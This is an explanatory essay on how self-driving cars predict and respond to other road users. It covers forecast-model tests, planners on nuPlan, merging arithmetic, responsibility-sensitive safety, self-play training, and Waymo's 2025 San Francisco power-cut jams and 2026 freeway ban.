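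Which road users are relevant also depends on what the car is trying to do, since an agent's best response depends on its own payoffs. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving agents with the same design and training data but different rewards. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, agents penalized for getting dangerously close to others directed more attention to them even when no collision threatened, by an average of 151%. Attention in a neural network is only a rough sign of what information the network uses, but the difference suggests that a car may overlook people because its reward did too little to encourage tracking them.

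### Does deleting irrelevant cars leave the forecast alone?

If a road user has no influence on the car, removing it from the scene shouldn't change a forecast of where the car will go. Roelofs and colleagues tested several leading prediction models for this. Each model forecast six possible paths for the car that had recorded the scene, and the researchers measured the average distance between the best of these and the path the car actually took.

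They then deleted every road user that no labeller had picked. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because better forecasts in 43% of the scenes partly offset worse ones elsewhere. In a typical scene, the error changed by 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original size. For the other models, the change was between 25% and 35%. Most forecasts barely moved, but a few shifted by more than a metre, and some by as much as eight.

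The number of deletions explains part of this. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 metres across the models, compared with 0.145 metres when they deleted the relevant ones. So the models did distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

Roelofs and colleagues also found scenes in which the models seemed to use other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they had a detailed map. A row of parked cars is evidence of where the kerb is, even though it may not affect what a driver should do. A model that relies on this evidence can make errors when the parked cars are missing. Deleting some stationary road users at random during training made one model less sensitive to such deletions and more accurate on the original scenes.

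### Do better forecasts make for better driving?

A car needs forecasts of other road users' movements only to choose its own path, and some errors in a forecast don't affect that choice. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It tested each planner on 1,118 scenarios lasting 15 seconds each, with scores from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules.

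Their own planner, PDM-Closed, makes almost the simplest possible forecast, which is that everyone will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. It then chooses a path in four steps:

1. Find the centre of the lane that leads towards the destination.
2. Propose 15 paths, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. Simulate each path for four seconds and score it against the forecasts.
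4. Follow the best path, unless it would lead to a collision within two seconds, in which case brake hard.

The table gives a second score, which measures how closely each planner predicted the path a human driver took in the same situation.

| Planner | What it uses about others | Driving score | Match with the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Nothing | 54 | 86 |
| PlanCNN, the best of the earlier learned planners | An overhead image of the scene | 72 | 64 |
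| Intelligent Driver Model, a rule from 2000 | The distance to the vehicle ahead | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed without forecasts | Current positions | 86 | not reported |
| PDM-Closed | Constant-speed forecasts | 92 | 42 |

The planner that best matched human drivers had no information about other road users. It matched them well because most drivers spend most of their time following their lane, but when it had to drive, its small errors built up until it left the road. A different planner drove best but predicted human driving poorly, sometimes because it chose a different but equally good lane.

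The forecasts themselves accounted for six points of the score, which leaves little room for a more sophisticated model of other road users to improve it. But nuPlan is poorly suited to showing the benefit of such a model. In one version of the test, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model and stay in the centre of their lanes. Neither version includes a driver who hesitates and then waves the car through. PDM-Closed also never deliberately changes lanes, the manoeuvre in which other drivers' responses matter most. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that the simulator gives planners perfect information about where everything is.

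In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods of predicting other road users' movements, each with two planners, in a simulator where crowds of cars, cyclists and pedestrians respond to the self-driving car. They found no significant link between a method's accuracy on recorded data and how well the car drove.

The main reason for the mismatch between forecast accuracy and driving quality was that a car's forecasts change what happens next. If the car expects a cyclist to stop, it keeps going, and the cyclist then reacts to that. A recording contains only what the cyclist did in response to the original car. When the researchers measured accuracy during the simulated drives instead, it tracked driving quality much better. They calculate that this difference accounted for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler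 planner and 70.3% with the more advanced one. Counting only errors about road users who might affect the car's plan also helped, but much less.

The speed of the forecasting method also mattered, because the advanced planner needs many forecasts for each decision and a slow method leaves it less time to compare options. Tran and colleagues ran the simulation in real time and then slowed it down to give the planner up to 30 times as long.

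| Prediction method | Time per forecast | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger network that uses the map and other vehicles | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest match among recorded paths | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

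With enough time, the neural networks matched the constant-speed forecast but hardly beat it. Faster hardware would narrow the gap in real time, so these results don't rule out elaborate models for a current car, but they do show that a forecast has to improve decisions enough to make up for the delay it causes.

Planners still mix rules with learning. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a planner that combined the two, and *Mosaic* (2026) presents a general framework for doing so. Rules have since lost their advantage over learning, as a learned policy set new records in 2025 without copying human drivers.

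### When other drivers respond to the car

Forecasts matter more when the car needs somebody else to make room. Suppose it wants to join a slow line of traffic. Merging saves 4 seconds if the driver behind the gap yields. If that driver doesn't, the car has to brake and pull back, which is as bad as a delay of 20 seconds. If p is the probability that the driver yields, merging is worth

4p − 20(1 − p)

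seconds on average. This is positive only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of being wrong. If a failed merge were as bad as a delay of 20,000 seconds, p would have to be above 99.98%.

The value of partner information, here the expected time saved by knowing whether the driver will yield, is greatest at the threshold.

| Probability of yielding | Merging without knowing saves | Best choice | Value of knowing |
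|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8 s | Wait | 2.0 s |
| 70% | −3.2 s | Wait | 2.8 s |
| 83% | 0 s | Either | 3.3 s |
| 95% | 2.8 s | Merge | 1.0 s |

The car can get some of this information by watching the gap. Suppose 70% of drivers yield. Of these, 80% slow down early enough for the car to notice, but so do 10% of the drivers who won't yield. If the gap widens, the probability of yielding rises to 95% and the car should merge. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 34% and the car should wait. This policy saves 1.6 seconds on average, and the car doesn't need to know whether the other driver is polite, cautious or drowsy.

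Many drivers slow down only because they see a car starting to move over. Suppose 70% yield to a car that only indicates and 90% yield to one that also edges towards the line. A car that edges over would save 1.6 seconds on average by merging, even if it can't judge the gap. A car that assumes other drivers will carry on as they are will wait for a gap that may never come.

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described an extreme version of this in 2010, which they called the *freezing robot problem*. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. If the crowd is dense enough, no such path exists, so the robot stops or takes a long detour. More accurate forecasts don't solve this, because even perfect forecasts wouldn't create a path. People can cross the same crowd because they make room for one another.

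Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's jointly, giving more probability to combinations in which they all adjust a little to avoid colliding. Trautman and colleagues later tested this with a real robot in 488 runs through crowds. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one. Ignoring people's reactions therefore made the robot more dangerous as well as slower.

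Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied a similar idea to cars in 2016. They modelled the other driver as someone who responds to the car in the way that best serves goals such as keeping up speed and staying clear of other vehicles. The car predicts how the driver would respond to each path it might take, then picks the path with the best predicted outcome. The researchers estimated the driver's goals from examples of human driving, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning.

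The resulting cars developed tactics that nobody had programmed. A car could merge in front of a person to make them slow down, or back up slightly at a junction to encourage them to go first. This is one of the few cases in driving where a car can use a model of a partner's goals to make decisions it couldn't make by watching alone, because it has to predict how the driver would respond to something it hasn't done yet. But the car uses the goals only to predict that response, so a model that takes the car's planned path as an input and predicts how others will react would also work. Several groups have trained such models directly on recorded traffic.

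The method's weakness is that it assumes the other driver notices the car, can tell what it is about to do and responds sensibly. Someone looking at a phone may do none of these. In a follow-up study, Sadigh and colleagues had the car first test whether the driver was paying attention by making a small move, such as nudging towards the next lane.

### How much may a car take for granted?

A more cautious approach is to rely on other road users only for what they can be held responsible for. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which turns a driver's duties into formulas that a computer can check. The car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way when another driver fails to give it, be careful where it can't see, and avoid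 a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For a car following another, the rule sets a minimum gap of

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, decelerating at B. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it might be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b or harder.

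Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. The response time is half a second, and the rear car could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before it brakes. The gap then depends on how hard each car can brake:

| Rear car is sure to brake at | Front car brakes at most at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 45 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 66 m |
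| 2 m/s², on a slippery patch | 8 m/s² | 143 m |

The formula omits where either driver is going and how likely they are to brake. Such worst-case planning can work badly between agents that share a goal, but it is easier to justify when a wrong guess could kill someone.

It isn't truly the worst case, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no car can guarantee its own safety, since a car surrounded by others can't escape if they close in. Their rules therefore assume that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. When a car merges, it uses the same formula for the gap it leaves to the car behind, so it relies on that driver to respond within half a second and brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. Like Sadigh's car, it depends on a partner model, but it relies only on other drivers' duty to avoid a collision rather than on their courtesy, so its model fits almost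 everybody on the road.

If every car followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. Critics have focused on the assumptions. In 2019, Philip Koopman and two colleagues found that the formula's safety on real roads depends on details such as friction, slopes and the condition of the brakes. A car can't predict with certainty how well the one in front will stop, and assuming the most extreme case for everything would require gaps too large for ordinary traffic. The table shows how quickly the distance grows.

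Other drivers also tend to move into large gaps, and the car then has to fall back again. A merging car that waits for 58 metres of clear road behind it may wait a long time at rush hour, even though the driver behind would have let it in with 20. The rules determine who would be responsible for a crash, but a car that follows them can still be hit by someone who doesn't.

In 2022, the engineering organisation IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the assumptions about other road users that a self-driving car's safety model must state explicitly. The standard doesn't set numerical values for these assumptions. Choosing the values means deciding how much a car may rely on other people, which can differ between a motorway and a street outside a school.

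### Learning to drive without watching people

A car could learn by driving among copies of itself instead of modelling human drivers. Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple tried this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator could produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training without any human data.

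The finished policy beat the best earlier results on all three independent benchmarks it was tested on, including nuPlan. In the researchers' own simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

Self-play usually produces agents that work well only with copies of themselves, as it did in Hanabi and Overcooked. The result was probably better here partly because the copies weren't all alike. A single network controlled every road user, but the researchers varied the type of vehicle and the weights in each one's reward, so that some drove cautiously and others aggressively. The policy therefore practised with varied partners in a huge number of situations, and both kinds of variety had helped in Overcooked.

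Much of what a driver needs to know was also built into the simulation. The map gave the lanes and their direction, so agents didn't have to discover which side to drive on, the largest arbitrary choice in driving. The reward penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights.

Other conventions are harder to recover in this way:

- **Order at junctions:** self-play can teach cars to take turns at an unmarked junction, but not necessarily in the order that local people expect.
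- **Signals between drivers:** a flash of the headlights often means "go ahead" in Britain and "I'm coming through" in some other countries. Nothing about the flash itself favours either meaning.
- **Special roles:** a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. If no simulated road user has this authority, no amount of practice will reveal it.

Benchmarks built from recordings are unlikely to expose such gaps. Recorded drivers can't be confused by a car that goes out of turn, and drivers that follow a simple rule have no expectations to violate. So the results show that a policy trained without human data can drive safely around human movements, but they are weaker evidence about whether people would find its driving easy to understand.

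In *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky first trained a network to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving. Agents then learned through self-play, with a penalty that grew as their choices departed from the network's. The penalty was meant to make the agents tend to settle on a way of sharing the road that people use, when several would work. The network didn't have to drive well to serve this purpose.

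Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents reached their goals 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time and left the road 3.5% of the time. They drove more like people than agents trained by self-play alone, and did better on measures of how well they would coordinate with human drivers, particularly in scenes with a lot of interaction. A 3% collision rate would be far too high on a real road, but the researchers meant the agents mainly as realistic partners for training and testing other cars.

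Half an hour of ordinary driving contains many examples of how people follow, merge and turn, but it is unlikely to include a power cut or a police blockade. For rare events like these, the car would need more data, a rule or help from a person.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Drivers could no longer rely on those lights to know when others would stop. The rule at a dark junction is to treat it as a four-way stop, where drivers have to watch one another and take turns.

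Waymo's cars had this rule, but many of them blocked streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross, while others stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested confirmation first. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't explain what triggered the requests, so uncertainty about what human drivers would do without lights could have played a part.

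The partners that mattered most in this account were the company's other cars. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive each minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 12 minutes. The other cars affect it only through the length of the queue, so it doesn't need to know where they are or what they plan to do. An estimate of the waiting time would be enough for it to decide whether to ask, cross without asking or pull over before reaching the junction.

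Some robotaxis also blocked others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same choice in the same situation, so a rule that is harmless when one car follows it can stop traffic when hundreds do. Two identical adaptive agents had a similar problem in Mu and colleagues' coordination game, where they kept choosing the same option.

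Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. None of these changes requires a better model of individual drivers.

### Patrol cars on Interstate 280

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after two incidents. On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

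In the second incident, which is more relevant here, officers were clearing debris using a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars slow or stop all the lanes behind them while colleagues remove a hazard. Brian Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo approached the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol vehicles and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to the line.

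How a self-driving car should respond to two cars stopped ahead on a freeway depends on their role. If they have broken down and there is room beside them, it may be reasonable to pass slowly. If they are patrol cars holding traffic for a traffic break, the best response is to stay behind them, however wide the opening is. Their positions and speeds could be identical in both cases, so the self-driving car might correctly predict that they will stay where they are and still do the wrong thing.

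It is not known whether the car made this particular mistake. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote that it "couldn't recognize" the blockade, but that is a journalist's description, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a diagnosis. If the car failed to identify the vehicles as police, it would need better perception. If it identified them but didn't know what a traffic break is, it would need a rule about traffic breaks. If it knew that but misjudged whether the lane beside them was closed, it would need better judgement of the scene.

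The DMV's stated reason for the ban was repeated incursions into construction zones where people were working, not the traffic break. Its spokesperson described this hazard to the Associated Press and mentioned similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had paused freeway rides that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. To stay out of a construction zone, a car mainly has to recognise cones, signs and closed lanes. Entering the zone is dangerous because of the workers and vehicles inside, but a car that has correctly seen the closure doesn't need to predict what they will do.

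The conditions for lifting the ban are broader. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets. The company has cited 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. A car can have a good record of this kind and still handle a rare situation badly, because rare situations contribute little to an average.

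New California rules also let emergency officials direct self-driving cars without relying on the cars to interpret the scene. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules in April. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the officials can electronically instruct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

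That works better for a fire or a long closure than for a traffic break. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels two miles in two minutes, and by then it may have reached the patrol cars. For the last stretch of road, it still has to recognise who is in front of it and what they are allowed to ask it to do.
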